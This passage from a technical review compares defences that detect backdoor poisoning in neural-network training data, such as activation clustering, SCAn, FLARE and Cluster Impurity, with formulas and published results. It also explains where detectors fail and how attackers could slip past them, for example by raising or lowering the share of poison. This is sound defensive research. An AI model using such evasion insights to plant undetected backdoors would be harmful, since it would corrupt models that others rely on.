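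More generally, suppose all classes are equally far apart, the poison comes in equal parts from m of them, and there is too little of it to move the centre of the class it is labelled as. The rule then marks the combined cluster only if the poison from each source class lies at least m/(m + 1) of the way from that centre to the source's centre. That fraction is one half for one source, two thirds for two, and nine tenths for nine, the number of source digits in Guo and colleagues' MNIST attacks. Splitting the labelled class into more than two clusters might help by separating the poison from different sources.

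### Missing sources and similar classes

Clean-label poison already belongs to the target class, so there may be no other class for it to resemble. The same problem arises if an attacker adds pictures that belong to no class in the dataset, such as photographs of cats among traffic signs. The nearest class could then be any of them, so a guess at the source class would be meaningless.

False alarms are most likely between similar classes. When k-means halves a clean Gaussian class, the centre of each half lies about 0.8σ from the centre of the class, where σ is again the standard deviation along the widest direction. The rule would mark one of the halves only if the centre of another class lay within about 1.6σ of this class's centre along the same line. Two classes of similar width would overlap heavily at that distance, and a network that classifies its training data well should keep them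 farther apart, so the median rule should rarely raise a false alarm on a class that splits evenly.

The distance rule is more likely to flag clean data when a class has distinct subgroups. In Chen and colleagues' merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s, the smaller cluster may have been mostly one digit. If it contained the 9s, and the 4s were a class of their own, the 9s could easily lie closer to the 4s than to the centre of their mixed class. The rule would then mark nearly a third of the class as poisoned.

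The number of classes also matters, because the rule marks a cluster if just one other label is close enough. With 1,000 classes, it compares each cluster with 999 other medians, and some of those classes are likely to be close.

### Coordinates that change from class to class

Comparing medians across classes assumes that they are in the same space, but activation clustering usually compresses each class separately. The first coordinate might then describe brightness for speed-limit signs and viewing angle for stop signs, so the difference between the two would be meaningless.

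Another problem is that PCA and ICA normally begin by centring the data, which means subtracting its average. If the defender runs them on one class at a time, every class's average becomes (0, 0, …, 0). Under a rule based on averages, each cluster would then be exactly as far from every other class as from its own. The patent's rule counts a tie as poison, so it would mark every cluster in the dataset. Medians would be close to zero but not exactly zero, so the decisions would depend on small, irrelevant differences between each class's median and its average.

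Three open-source libraries offer a "distance" option, and their manuals leave its meaning unclear:

- TrojanVision reduces the activations class by class, to ten dimensions by default. Its manual describes poisoned clusters only as "far from their own class center". The function behind the option also takes the centres of all classes as input, which suggests that it may compare classes as the patent does.
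- IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documents the option as using "the distance between the clusters". It also describes the activations as "reduced by class".
- BackdoorBench lists the option, along with a setting for the number of PCA dimensions, but does not define the distance.

None of these manuals mentions a shared space for the classes or gives accuracy figures for the option. Users would need to check the code first to see which distance it computes. The patent defines the medians for points projected onto a two-dimensional surface, but its description of the rule does not specify whether all labels share one projection. Even if they do, ten classes well separated in hundreds of dimensions can easily overlap on a plane.

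Tamang addresses a similar problem with another score, the spectral signature. This is the square of a sample's distance from its class average, measured along the direction in which the class varies most. Raw scores are not comparable across classes, so Tamang replaces each one with its percentile rank within the class. Percentiles work for ranking samples, but they would not help the median rule, which depends on the distance between a cluster and another class.

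A simple fix is to split each class in its own compressed space, then compute the medians from the full activations using the same cluster memberships. The defender could also fit one projection to all classes together. The centres of ten classes span at most nine dimensions, so about ten components are enough to represent the differences between them, although PCA may not choose those directions.

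Some related methods use a shared space for all classes from the start. To defend a classifier of spoken commands, Thebaud (2026) learns a representation of all the recordings without using their labels, clusters them together, and keeps only those with the most common label in their cluster. An attacker's false labels cannot influence the representation, and a mislabelled recording should end up among others from its source class, where its label is in the minority.

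Guo and colleagues describe a defence that applies the same idea to individual samples. It removes a sample if most of its k nearest neighbours among the activations have a different label. This should work for poison scattered among samples of its source class. But if the poison forms a tight group with more than k members, most of each poisoned sample's neighbours will be other poisoned samples with the same false label, so the defence won't remove it.

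### Distances within a single class

Taken literally, the rule in TrojanVision's manual needs only one class. But when that class is split into two clusters, the smaller one is always farther from the class average. If the clusters hold shares s and 1 − s of the class and their averages are a distance m apart, the first cluster's average is (1 − s)m from the class average and the second's is sm. With a 15/85 split and m = 10, the distances are 8.5 and 1.5. Choosing the farther cluster is therefore the same as choosing the smaller one, and it also picks the wrong cluster when most of the class is poisoned.

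A large gap m between the two clusters suggests that the class contains two distinct groups. But the gap is the same measured from either cluster, so it can't show which one is poisoned. It also grows with the spread of the class, so a threshold on the raw gap will tend to flag the classes with the most variation.

Rescaling each class separately helps here, although it spoils comparisons between classes. After whitening, the two halves of a clean Gaussian class always lie about 1.6 apart. If k-means isolates 15% poison, the gap is between 2.2 and 2.8, by the approximation used earlier for whitened data. A threshold of 2 would separate these two cases. The silhouette score also takes the spread of the clusters into account.

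*AUROR* is an early defence that sets a threshold on the distance between clusters. It was designed for collaborative learning, in which users train on their own data and send only masked updates to a shared model, and it clusters users instead of training samples. For each number in the updates, the server uses k-means to divide the users into two groups by the values they submitted. If the centres of the groups are more than a distance α apart, the server flags that number as a possible sign of an attack and treats the smaller group as suspicious. It excludes any user who is in the suspicious group for more than half of the flagged numbers.

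The threshold α was 0.02 for MNIST and 0.0045 for German traffic signs, because the normal spread of the values depends on the data. A defender has to know roughly how large the gaps are when there is no attack, which is difficult without trusted data.

In the MNIST tests, 30 users trained a model together, and the malicious ones labelled images of one digit as another. When 30% of the users were malicious, the undefended model's accuracy fell by 24% on average, while the defended model's fell by 3%. These attacks used no trigger, so the tests did not measure how well the method detects backdoors.

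Attackers can keep the gap below α by poisoning less of their data, but in the *AUROR* experiments this made the attacks much less successful. The same may not be true of backdoors, since some worked on MNIST with only 2.5% of the target class poisoned.

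## Cohesiveness: testing whether two groups fit better than one

Since k-means splits even clean classes in two, a cohesiveness test measures how well the two clusters fit the data. If the samples in each cluster lie close together and far from the other cluster, the class probably mixes two kinds of data, one of which may be poison. If the clusters aren't clearly separated, k-means has probably just split a single group.

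### The silhouette score

For one sample, let a be its average distance to the other samples in its own cluster, and b its average distance to the samples in the other cluster. The sample's silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A sample's silhouette score is close to 1 when the sample lies much nearer to its own cluster, 0 when it lies equally near to both, and negative when it lies nearer to the other cluster. The score of a class is the average over its samples.

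Suppose a class has six samples on a line, and k-means has split them into {0, 1, 2} and {9, 10, 11}.

| Sample | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8 | 0.81 |

The other three samples mirror these, so the class scores 0.85. K-means splits the evenly spaced numbers 0 to 5 into {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. The values of a are the same as before, but those of b fall to 4, 3 and 2, and the class scores 0.51. This data has no gap, yet its score is above 0.5, which a common rule of thumb treats as a reasonable clustering.

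The class score is an average over samples, so a small cluster contributes little to it. For example, if three poisoned samples form a tight group at the edge of a wide cloud of 97 clean ones, the poisoned samples might score 0.90 and the clean ones 0.10, which gives a class score of 0.12. A small batch of poison raises the class score noticeably only if it lies far enough from the clean samples to raise their scores too.

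### Why the cut-off depends on the number of dimensions

Evenly spaced points on a line score 0.51, but clean classes in activation clustering score about 0.1. Most of the difference comes from the number of dimensions. Cutting a class in half separates the halves along only one direction. In every other direction, two samples from opposite halves differ as much as two from the same half, so the cut matters less to the total distance as the number of dimensions grows.

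A rough formula shows the size of the effect. Suppose a clean class is a Gaussian cloud in D dimensions, whitened so that its variance is 1 in every direction, and k-means halves it. The average squared distance between two samples is 2(D − 2/π) if they are in the same half and 2(D + 2/π) if they are in different halves. Taking the square roots as typical values of a and b gives

s ≈ 1 − √((D − 2/π) / (D + 2/π)).

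This comes to 0.53 in one dimension, 0.28 in two, 0.10 in six, 0.06 in ten and 0.04 in fourteen. A score of 0.2 is therefore unremarkable for a clean class in two dimensions but suspicious in ten. Without whitening, a few high-variance directions dominate the distances, so the data behaves as if it had fewer dimensions and clean classes score higher.

A defender who changes the layer, the reduction method or the number of components has to set the cut-off again. Chen and colleagues recommend finding the normal score from a clean, trusted dataset. The defender would run the same pipeline on trusted samples of each class and set the cut-off above their scores. With this step, activation clustering loses the advantage of needing no trusted data.

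### Scores of clean and poisoned classes

Chen and colleagues suggest a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15 for defenders without trusted data. They base this on the same ten classes they used to test the size rule, with the activations reduced to ten independent components. The clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11. Nine of the ten poisoned classes scored between 0.10 and 0.33, and the tenth, warning signs, scored 0.09, the same as without poison.

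The failure on the warning signs may be due to the amount of poison, which was about 30% there and 15% or less in the other classes. Whitening fixes the total variance in each direction at 1. If the poison and the clean samples form two equally spread groups, the distance between their means can't exceed 1/√(p(1 − p)), which shrinks as p approaches one half. For perfectly separated groups, the approximation used above becomes

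s ≈ 1 − √(2(D − 1) / (2(D − 1) + 1/(p(1 − p)))).

With D = 10, the formula gives 0.23 for 9% poison, 0.17 for 15% and 0.11 for 29%. Chen and colleagues measured 0.30 for the film reviews with 9% poison, an average of 0.19 for the eight classes with 15%, and 0.09 for the warning signs with 29%. Individual classes with 15% poison ranged from 0.10 to 0.33, so the formula is only a guide to the trend. Unlike the other data, the warning signs also included many kinds of genuine sign and poison from two source classes, either of which could have lowered the score.

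If the formula is roughly right, an attacker can lower the silhouette score by adding more poison. Above about 38% poison, the score would be below 0.10 even if the poison were perfectly separated.

Chen and colleagues also tried the gap statistic, another test of one cluster against two. It measures how much splitting the data reduces the scatter within clusters, then compares that with the reduction for artificial data that has no clusters. Unlike the silhouette score, which is undefined for a single cluster, it can rate one cluster and two on the same scale. They found it "largely unsuccessful" but gave no figures or explanation. One possible reason is that real clean classes are less evenly spread than the artificial data, so they, like poisoned classes, seem to fit two clusters better than one.

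### Silhouette first, then size

The silhouette score describes a whole class, so a high score doesn't show which of the two clusters is poisoned. Chen and colleagues identify it with the size rule, treating the smaller cluster of a high-scoring class as poisoned.

By default, TrojanVision uses a stricter version, which marks a cluster only if the class's silhouette score is above 0.10 and the cluster holds less than 35% of the class. The table applies these defaults to Chen and colleagues' ten classes. For the clean classes, the size of the smaller cluster appears in brackets where it affects the decision.

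| Class | Score when poisoned | Decision | Score when clean | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 | 0.21 | caught | 0.08 | passes |
| MNIST 1 | 0.33 | caught | 0.11 (42%) | passes on size |
| MNIST 2 | 0.10 | borderline | 0.08 | passes |
| MNIST 3 | 0.21 | caught | 0.08 | passes |
| MNIST 4 | 0.22 | caught | 0.09 (30%) | passes on score |
| MNIST 5 | 0.16 | caught | 0.08 | passes |
| MNIST 7, 8 and 9 merged | 0.15 | caught | 0.11 (30%) | wrongly flagged |
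| LISA speed limits | 0.13 | caught | 0.11 (37%) | passes on size |
| LISA warning signs | 0.09 | missed | 0.09 | passes |
| Rotten Tomatoes, negative | 0.30 | caught | 0.07 | passes |

The rule catches eight of the ten poisoned classes and misses the warning signs. The result for the 2s is unclear because it depends on decimal places lost in rounding. The rule also flags the merged digits, which are clean and would lose 30% of their data.

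The 35% size cut-off alone caught all ten poisoned classes, with two false alarms. Adding the silhouette condition avoids the false alarm on the clean 4s but misses the poisoned warning signs and perhaps the poisoned 2s. If missing a backdoor is worse than losing some data, the size cut-off works better alone, though ten classes are too few to be sure.

A silhouette threshold of 0.12 would also catch eight poisoned classes with no false alarms, but choosing 0.12 requires knowing which classes are poisoned. Clean classes score as high as 0.11 and poisoned ones as low as 0.09, so no threshold separates all the poisoned classes from all the clean ones.

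TrojanVision lets users change the number of dimensions, replace ICA with PCA, and set the silhouette threshold separately. If a user reduces the activations to two dimensions but keeps the threshold at 0.10, nearly every class will probably pass the silhouette test, which leaves only the size rule.

### SCAn: comparing one Gaussian with two

The silhouette score only compares distances within a single class. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces the statistical contamination analyser (SCAn), a test that also uses information from the other classes.

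It treats the activations of a sample as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + ε.

The identity μ is the same for every sample of a class, while the variation ε differs from sample to sample. In face recognition, eye colour is part of the identity, and pose and expression are part of the variation. SCAn assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class. This is plausible for faces or traffic signs, since light and viewing angle affect every class in similar ways, but less obvious for a dataset that mixes, say, fish and lorries.

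SCAn estimates the two parts with expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between estimating the hidden parts of each sample and updating the distributions they come from. The defender needs some trusted data, and Tang and colleagues varied the amount from 10% down to 1% of the size of the training set. SCAn then compares two explanations for each class:

- The class is clean, and its samples come from one Gaussian with mean μ and the shared covariance S.
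- The class is contaminated, and its samples come from two Gaussians with different means μ₁ and μ₂ but the same covariance S.

The likelihood-ratio test measures how much better the data fits the second explanation. If every sample belongs to one of the two groups, twice the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

Σ [(r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ) − (r − μ_j)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ_j)],

where μ_j is the mean of the sample's own group. For n samples with a share p in one group, the sum equals n p(1 − p)m², where m is the distance between the two group means, measured relative to the normal variation S.

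This is the quantity that k-means maximises, apart from the factor n and the way distance is measured. If speed-limit signs vary widely in brightness, k-means may split them into bright and dark signs. SCAn finds the same variation in every other class, so a difference in brightness adds little to m, while a sticker that appears in only one class adds much more.

The factor p(1 − p) still remains, however. By the same calculation as for k-means, m would have to be about 8 with 1% poison, so SCAn should still have trouble with very small amounts of poison.

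When the test favours two groups, SCAn divides the class with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates the groups relative to their spread. Guo and colleagues treat the smaller group as poisoned.

### How well SCAn detects poison

Guo and colleagues gave SCAn 100 trusted samples per class and set its threshold so that its false alarm rate on those samples averaged 5%. The table shows SCAn's average detection rates on MNIST for the 3 × 3 pixel pattern and the gradual change in brightness.

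| Poisoning ratio | Pattern, wrong labels | Brightness, wrong labels | Pattern, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 69.6% | 30.0% | not listed |
| 9.6% | 99.2% | 77.3% | 95.9% |
| 13.4% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| 18.6% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.0% |
| 35.9% | 99.6% | 100% | 95.9% |
| 55.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | not listed |

This is a large improvement on activation clustering, which missed most of the small-pattern poison at a ratio of 9.6% and all of it at 35.9%. The same threshold also gave a false alarm rate of about 5% on both clean and poisoned datasets, which no activation clustering threshold could do. For clean-label attacks at 9.6%, SCAn caught almost all the poison, where activation clustering had caught none, although only three attacks at that ratio had worked.

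Very small amounts of poison remained hard to detect, as the formula suggests. At a ratio of 2.5%, SCAn detected 20.7% of the small-pattern poison. With the brightness trigger at 5%, the AUC was 0.999 but the detection rate was only 30%. The test ranked the poisoned samples correctly, but its result was probably too low to cross the threshold for most target digits.

At 55% poisoning, SCAn marked every clean sample in the target class as poisoned and kept nearly all the poison. Activation clustering, with its fixed cut-off, flagged nothing. A more sensitive test does more damage here because it detects the contamination and then removes the wrong group.

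On traffic signs, the detection rate ranged from 73% at a 5% ratio to 93% at 35.9%, with no false alarms in the target class. Guo and colleagues also planted three different triggers in a face recognition dataset, each with its own target class. SCAn caught 66.7% of the poison, which suggests it found two of the target classes and missed the third.

SCAn can be too slow to use on high-dimensional activations. On clothing images, where the chosen layer had 9,216 features, it needed more than seven days on a desktop processor, so Guo and colleagues left it out of that comparison. A covariance matrix for 9,216 features has about 42 million distinct entries, compared with about 8,000 for the 128 features of their MNIST network.

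It is less clear how well SCAn works against sample-specific triggers, which differ from one image to the next. Guo and colleagues report that it performed badly against a trigger that slightly warps each image, and say that the method cannot work on such attacks. But Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, found that on CIFAR-10 it caught 87% of the poison from WaNet, another warping attack, when the network was PreAct-ResNet18. It caught none when the network was VGG19, so the choice of network seems to matter at least as much as the type of trigger.

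In the same tests with PreAct-ResNet18, SCAn detected 87% to 100% of the poisoned samples in nine of twelve attacks and none in the other three. Two of those were all-to-all attacks, in which the attacker relabels samples from each class as the next class, so every class is a target. Yuan and colleagues suggest that SCAn fails against attacks with many targets because it flags classes that stand out from the rest, and a poisoned class doesn't stand out when most classes contain poison.

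### Tight clusters and dispersed classes

Some newer methods test for unusually tight data, and others for unusually dispersed data. Both can be signs of poisoning, because the poisoned samples can be tightly clustered while the class that contains them is dispersed.

The variance of a class with a poisoned share p is

V = (1 − p)V_clean + pV_poison + p(1 − p)d²,

where V_clean and V_poison are the variances of the two groups and d is the distance between their means. Suppose V_clean = 4, V_poison = 1, p = 0.2 and d = 10. The poison is four times less variable than the clean data, perhaps because every poisoned image contains the same sticker. But V = 3.2 + 0.2 + 16 = 19.4, so the class as a whole is nearly five times more variable than it would be without poison.

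A defender who confuses the two measures could easily make the wrong decision. In this example, deleting the more dispersed cluster would remove the clean data, whereas Lin and colleagues' compactness rule flags the tighter cluster.

It is also an assumption that poisoned samples form a tight cluster. They may vary more than the clean samples if they come from nine source classes or if each image has a different trigger. The class could then still be dispersed, but the tighter cluster would be the clean one.

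### FLARE: the more stable cluster

*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) searches the whole dataset at once for a tight cluster. It combines information from every hidden layer because poison does not always separate in the last one. In the paper's all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, with a small patch as the trigger, poisoned and clean images were distinct in shallow and middle layers, but the difference faded in deeper ones.

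Each layer of an image network produces a set of feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where in the image a feature appears. FLARE uses the mean and variance that the network recorded in training to calculate how typical each value in a map is. It keeps only the least typical value from each map, because a trigger should produce unusually large or small values somewhere. FLARE then represents each image by these values from all layers and compresses them with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close.

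Next, FLARE uses the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN, which does not need the number of clusters in advance. HDBSCAN connects samples that lie close enough together and gradually tightens the definition of "close enough". As it does so, large clusters break into smaller ones. The strictness at each stage is the density level λ, which is the inverse of a distance between neighbours. FLARE takes the first split, into two clusters, and defines the stability of each as

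κ = λ_end − λ_start,

where λ_start is the level at which the cluster appears and λ_end the level at which it breaks up. It marks the cluster with the larger κ as poisoned.

HDBSCAN's usual measure of stability adds up the density levels over all members, which favours large clusters. Suppose 45,000 clean images form a cluster that lasts from λ = 0.5 to 0.8, and 5,000 poisoned ones form a cluster that lasts from 0.5 to 2.0. If all members stay until the end, the usual measure gives the clean cluster 13,500 and the poisoned one 7,500. FLARE's definition gives them 0.3 and 1.5. Cluster size does not affect these values, so the rule does not need the poison to be a minority of its class.

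Clean images also form tight clusters, one for each class, especially in the last layers, where the network separates the classes. FLARE therefore leaves out the last layers one at a time until the larger cluster is stable enough, with a default threshold of 0.02. The goal is a set of layers in which clean images of all classes lie together and the poisoned images are separate.

Hou and colleagues tested FLARE against 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, poisoning 10% of the dataset. It caught more than 95% of the poisoned images in 21 attacks and 80.5% in the other. It wrongly flagged at most 0.27% of the clean images in any attack. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it caught at least 93% of the poisoned images in each of the ten attacks tested. When they reduced the poison to 2% of the dataset in five of the CIFAR-10 attacks, detection stayed close to 100%.

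Activation clustering caught less than 1% of the poison in all fourteen CIFAR-10 attacks that were all-to-all or assigned random wrong labels. However, it separated the poison almost perfectly in Chen and colleagues' MNIST attack, which also targeted every class. Hou and colleagues used more complex images and a deeper network, and either could explain the difference.

Results for ordinary attacks with one target class are hard to compare between papers. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by the same basic patch attack, activation clustering caught 99.5% of the poison in Hou and colleagues' tests and none in Yuan and colleagues' tests. About half of the target class is poison at that rate, so small differences in the set-up can decide whether the size rule works. When a newer method beats activation clustering at this poisoning rate, the reason may be mainly that the size rule failed.

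FLARE always marks one of the two clusters as poisoned, so it has no way to classify a dataset as clean. This did almost no harm on clean CIFAR-10, where it flagged only 0.01% of the images, or about five. On clean Tiny ImageNet, it flagged 2.89%. The marked cluster was small in both cases, but the rule does not guarantee that.

The stability threshold can cause much larger errors. With thresholds between 0.01 and 0.03, FLARE worked well against all five attacks Hou and colleagues tested. At 0.04, it flagged 34% of the clean images in a clean-label attack, and at 0.05 it also flagged 41% in the all-to-all patch attack. The detection rate was 100% in all of these cases, so a defender who knew only that the backdoor was gone would not notice the problem, but counting the removed images would reveal it.

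### Gradient circular distribution: the more dispersed class

Yuan and colleagues use dispersion to find the target class and then look for the poison inside it. They compare activation gradients rather than activations. These gradients measure how the network's score for the labelled class would change if each activation in a layer increased slightly. If two images have the same label and similar activations but depend on different features for that label, their gradients may point in different directions.

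The defender needs at least one trusted sample per class. For each class, the method measures the angle between the gradient of a trusted sample x₀ and that of every other sample. Yuan and colleagues call the distribution of these angles the gradient circular distribution. The method then picks the sample x* with the largest angle and measures all the angles again from there. The dispersion of the class is

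ρ = √(average of (cos θ₀ − cos θ*)²),

where θ₀ and θ* are a sample's angles to x₀ and x*. If all gradients point the same way, ρ is zero. If the clean samples point one way and the poisoned samples another, at an angle φ to them, every sample contributes the same amount and ρ = 1 − cos φ. For perpendicular groups, ρ = 1.

This result does not depend on p, the share of poison. Five poisoned samples in a class of 1,000 give the same dispersion as 500, as long as their gradients are equally different from those of clean samples. This is an advantage when there is little poison, because the silhouette score, SCAn and k-means all depend on p. In Yuan and colleagues' tests with 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or just under 5% of the target class, their method detected around 90% of the poison in most attacks, while the detection rates of SCAn and activation clustering were close to zero.

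To decide which classes are too dispersed, the method compares each class with the median class:

z = (ρ − median) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the classes' ρ values from their median. It does this for every layer, chooses the layer with the largest z, and marks any class whose z reaches e², or about 7.4. Within a marked class, it repeatedly removes the samples whose gradients are much closer to x* than to x₀, choosing a new x* each time. It stops where the distribution of the remaining samples has become stable.

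Yuan and colleagues used ten trusted samples per class and poisoned 10% of the data, or 5% for clean-label attacks. The table gives averages over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, all with PreAct-ResNet18.

| Method | CIFAR-10, detection | CIFAR-10, false alarms | Tiny ImageNet, detection | Tiny ImageNet, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 6.6% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
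| SCAn | 72.8% | 0.6% | 79.1% | 0.01% |
| Gradient circular distribution | 96.7% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the gradient method's detection rate was almost unchanged at 96.5%, but its false alarm rate rose to 1.9% on average and to 8.2% in the worst attack. The method took about five minutes on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card, compared with about one minute for activation clustering or SCAn.

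Yuan and colleagues also used the silhouette score to measure how far apart the poisoned and clean samples of the target class were. In the best layer for each of eight attacks, the score ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 for activations and from 0.47 to 0.70 for gradients. Gradients separated the samples better in every attack, though only slightly in one (0.466 against 0.457 for activations). All these scores are above the 0.09 to 0.33 that Chen and colleagues measured for poisoned classes, so their cut-off of 0.10 to 0.15 would be of little use here.

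The drawback of independence from p is that a single odd sample can become x* and produce the same dispersion as a large group of poisoned samples. When Yuan and colleagues added ten mislabelled clean images to a poisoned target class, its z rose from 21 to 49. This did no harm because the class was already poisoned, but by the same formula, a few ordinary labelling errors could make a clean class look poisoned. Measuring the angles from many of the most distant samples and averaging the results makes the method less dependent on any one of them.

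Averaging also helped against an attack designed to reduce the dispersion. Yuan and colleagues faintly blended a trigger image into correctly labelled pictures of the target class, and the resulting backdoor worked 88% of the time. With one distant sample, z was only 3.4 and the method found none of the poison. Averaging over 200 samples raised z to 8.5, and the method then found nearly all of it.

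Like SCAn, the z score works only if most classes are clean. For all-to-all attacks, Yuan and colleagues instead mark every class with ρ above 0.3. They chose this limit from the values for clean and target classes in their own CIFAR-10 experiments, so on other data a defender would again need trusted samples to learn how dispersed a clean class normally is.

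## Retraining and perturbation: testing how a suspect cluster behaves

Size, distance and cohesiveness all describe where a cluster's activations lie. Poisoned samples also change the network, because training on them creates the backdoor. A defender can test for this effect by retraining the network without the cluster, by altering the cluster's samples and checking whether the predictions change, or by adding the cluster's distinctive features to clean samples from other classes.

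### Exclusionary reclassification

To test a suspect cluster, Chen and colleagues remove it from the training set, train a new network on the remaining data, and use that network to classify the removed samples. If the cluster consists of stop signs with stickers, labelled as speed-limit signs, the new network should classify most of them as stop signs because it has had no training on the sticker. If the cluster consists of real speed-limit signs, the network should classify most of them correctly because it has trained on other speed-limit signs.

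Let l be the number of removed samples that the new network assigns to their own label, and p* the number it assigns to the most common other class. The score is

l / p*.

By default, the rule marks the cluster as poisoned if the score is below 1. For example, if the network classifies 140 of 150 removed "speed limits" as stop signs, 6 as speed limits and 4 as warning signs, the score is 6/140, or about 0.04. The most common other class, here stop signs, is also the likely source class.

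Chen and colleagues tested exclusionary reclassification on the same ten classes they used for the size and silhouette rules. Poisoned clusters scored between 0 and 0.13 and clean ones between 3.54 and 315.5, so any cut-off between 0.13 and 3.54 would have been right in all twenty cases. Neither the size rule nor the silhouette score separated the two groups so clearly. They concluded that exclusionary reclassification was the best of their automatic methods.

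The individual scores are less reliable than the gap between the two groups, because they don't always match the percentages published with them. For the clean 2s, the new network gave 97% of the removed images their own label. That leaves about 3% for all other classes, which implies a score above 25, but the published score is 8.35. The two figures may come from different clusters of the same class.

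K-means had also separated the poison almost perfectly in these experiments, so they don't show how the test performs on mixed clusters.

### When the new network learns the backdoor again

IBM applied for a patent on the test. The application, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Using Exclusionary Reclassification* (Angel, Chen and Ludwig, 2021), describes the second network as trained on "known legitimate data", although in practice the defender knows only that the data was in a different cluster.

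Suppose a class of 1,000 samples contains 150 poisoned ones, and k-means puts 125 of them in the suspect cluster and leaves 25 with the 850 clean samples. After the defender removes the suspect cluster, 2.9% of the remaining class is poison. Guo and colleagues planted working backdoors on MNIST with 2.5% poison. The new network could therefore learn the backdoor again and classify the removed samples as speed limits, and a defender following the rule would judge the cluster legitimate. The same could happen if k-means splits the class in half and leaves poison in both halves.

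The result also depends on which cluster the defender removes. Angel and colleagues suggest removing the smaller one. If 55% of the class is poison, the smaller cluster is the clean one, and the new network would learn "speed limit" only from stop signs with stickers. It would probably assign the real speed-limit signs to other classes, so the clean cluster would look poisoned.

Testing both clusters may not help. When the defender removes the poisoned cluster instead, the new network classifies its samples as stop signs, so both clusters look poisoned. The defender then knows that something is wrong with the class but not which cluster to delete. One clue might be that the poisoned samples are assigned almost entirely to one class, while the real speed-limit signs are spread across several. Chen and colleagues poisoned at most about a third of a class, so their results don't cover this situation.

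Poison from many source classes can also pass the default threshold. Suppose a share s of the cluster keeps its label and the rest divides evenly among m source classes. Then p* is (1 − s)/m of the cluster, and the score reaches 1 when

s = 1/(m + 1).

With one source class, a cluster passes only if the new network assigns half of its examples to their labelled class. With nine, as in Guo and colleagues' MNIST attacks, 10% is enough, even though the network assigns the other 90% to other classes. Comparing l with the total for all other classes would avoid this problem.

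In a clean-label attack, the new network should assign most of the removed samples the label they already have, because that label is correct. The poisoned cluster then passes the test, however well the clusters separate.

### The cost of retraining, and its use as a recheck

Testing every cluster separately takes one training run per cluster. With ten classes, each split into two clusters, that is 20 new networks, and with 1,000 classes it is 2,000. The defender could instead train a single new network after removing one cluster from every class, but the smaller clusters held 40% of the data on average in Chen and colleagues' clean classes, so that network would have far less training data and would make more mistakes on clean samples.

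The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses exclusionary reclassification as a recheck. It first marks suspect clusters with a size or distance rule, which takes less compute, and then tests only those clusters by retraining. If a cluster still looks poisoned, the library adds the suspected source class to its report and relabels the samples. The recheck can clear clean clusters that the first rule flagged by mistake, but it can't find poison that the first rule missed. The library sets no threshold for the recheck by default. TrojanVision lists four rules for choosing a cluster, none of which involves retraining.

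Defenders can use relabelled samples to repair the original network instead of replacing it. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned MNIST samples their source labels and continued training on those samples alone. This took 14 passes through the relabelled samples, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. Before the repair, a network trained with 33% poison had an error rate of 31% to 35% for every digit on a mixture of clean and triggered images. Afterwards, the rate was at most 1.6%. This method works best when the poison has one source, because a single new label would be wrong for most of a cluster drawn from nine digits.

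### Cluster Impurity: blurring the images

In *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) call retraining impractical when there are many classes. Their alternative, Cluster Impurity, uses only the network the defender has already trained. It assumes that blurring an image damages a small trigger more than the object in the picture. If blurring removes the trigger sticker from a stop sign, the backdoored network should classify it as a stop sign again.

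The method first replaces k-means with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each class as a combination of several Gaussian clouds, each with its own centre and shape. The defender chooses the number of clouds using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), adding another only if the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty for the extra parameters. The defender then assigns each sample to its most probable cloud, using the uncompressed activations of the last hidden layer.

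The poison can't be identified from the number of clusters alone. According to *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review that covers the same experiments, BIC gave one cluster for clean MNIST classes and two for poisoned ones. But on CIFAR-10 it gave 18 clusters across the ten classes, though only one class contained poison.

The defender then blurs every image with a small averaging filter and classifies both versions. The impurity of a cluster is

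(images whose predicted class changes after blurring) / (images in the cluster).

A cluster counts as poisoned if its impurity exceeds a threshold. Xiang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2, and the review uses 0.1. In the CIFAR-10 example, one cluster from the poisoned class had a much higher impurity than the other 17 clusters.

Their trigger was a single pixel brightened by a fixed amount. They added it to 1,000 pictures of aeroplanes and labelled them as birds, so about 17% of the bird class was poisoned. A 2 × 2 averaging filter spreads this change over four pixels at a quarter of its strength.

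For comparison, they gave activation clustering an unrealistic advantage by applying it only to the bird class and always removing the cluster with more poison.

| Change to the pixel | Activation clustering, detection | False alarms | Cluster Impurity, detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 62.2% | 5.7% | 96.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 76.3% | 4.0% | 97.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.40 | 84.7% | 3.6% | 98.5% | 0.4% |

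The false alarm rates are shares of all 50,000 clean images, but activation clustering's false alarms are all birds. Its 5.7% rate at the weakest setting is therefore about 2,850 of the 5,000 clean birds. The split was so poor that even with a perfect rule for choosing the cluster, the defender would have deleted more than half of the clean birds and still missed 38% of the poison.

Cluster Impurity did just as well when the poison came from 1,000 images each of aeroplanes, cars and horses. It caught between 97.6% and 99.5% of the poisoned images, although they now made up 37.5% of the bird class. After Xiang and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained, the backdoor hardly ever worked and accuracy on clean images didn't fall.

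### Triggers that survive blurring

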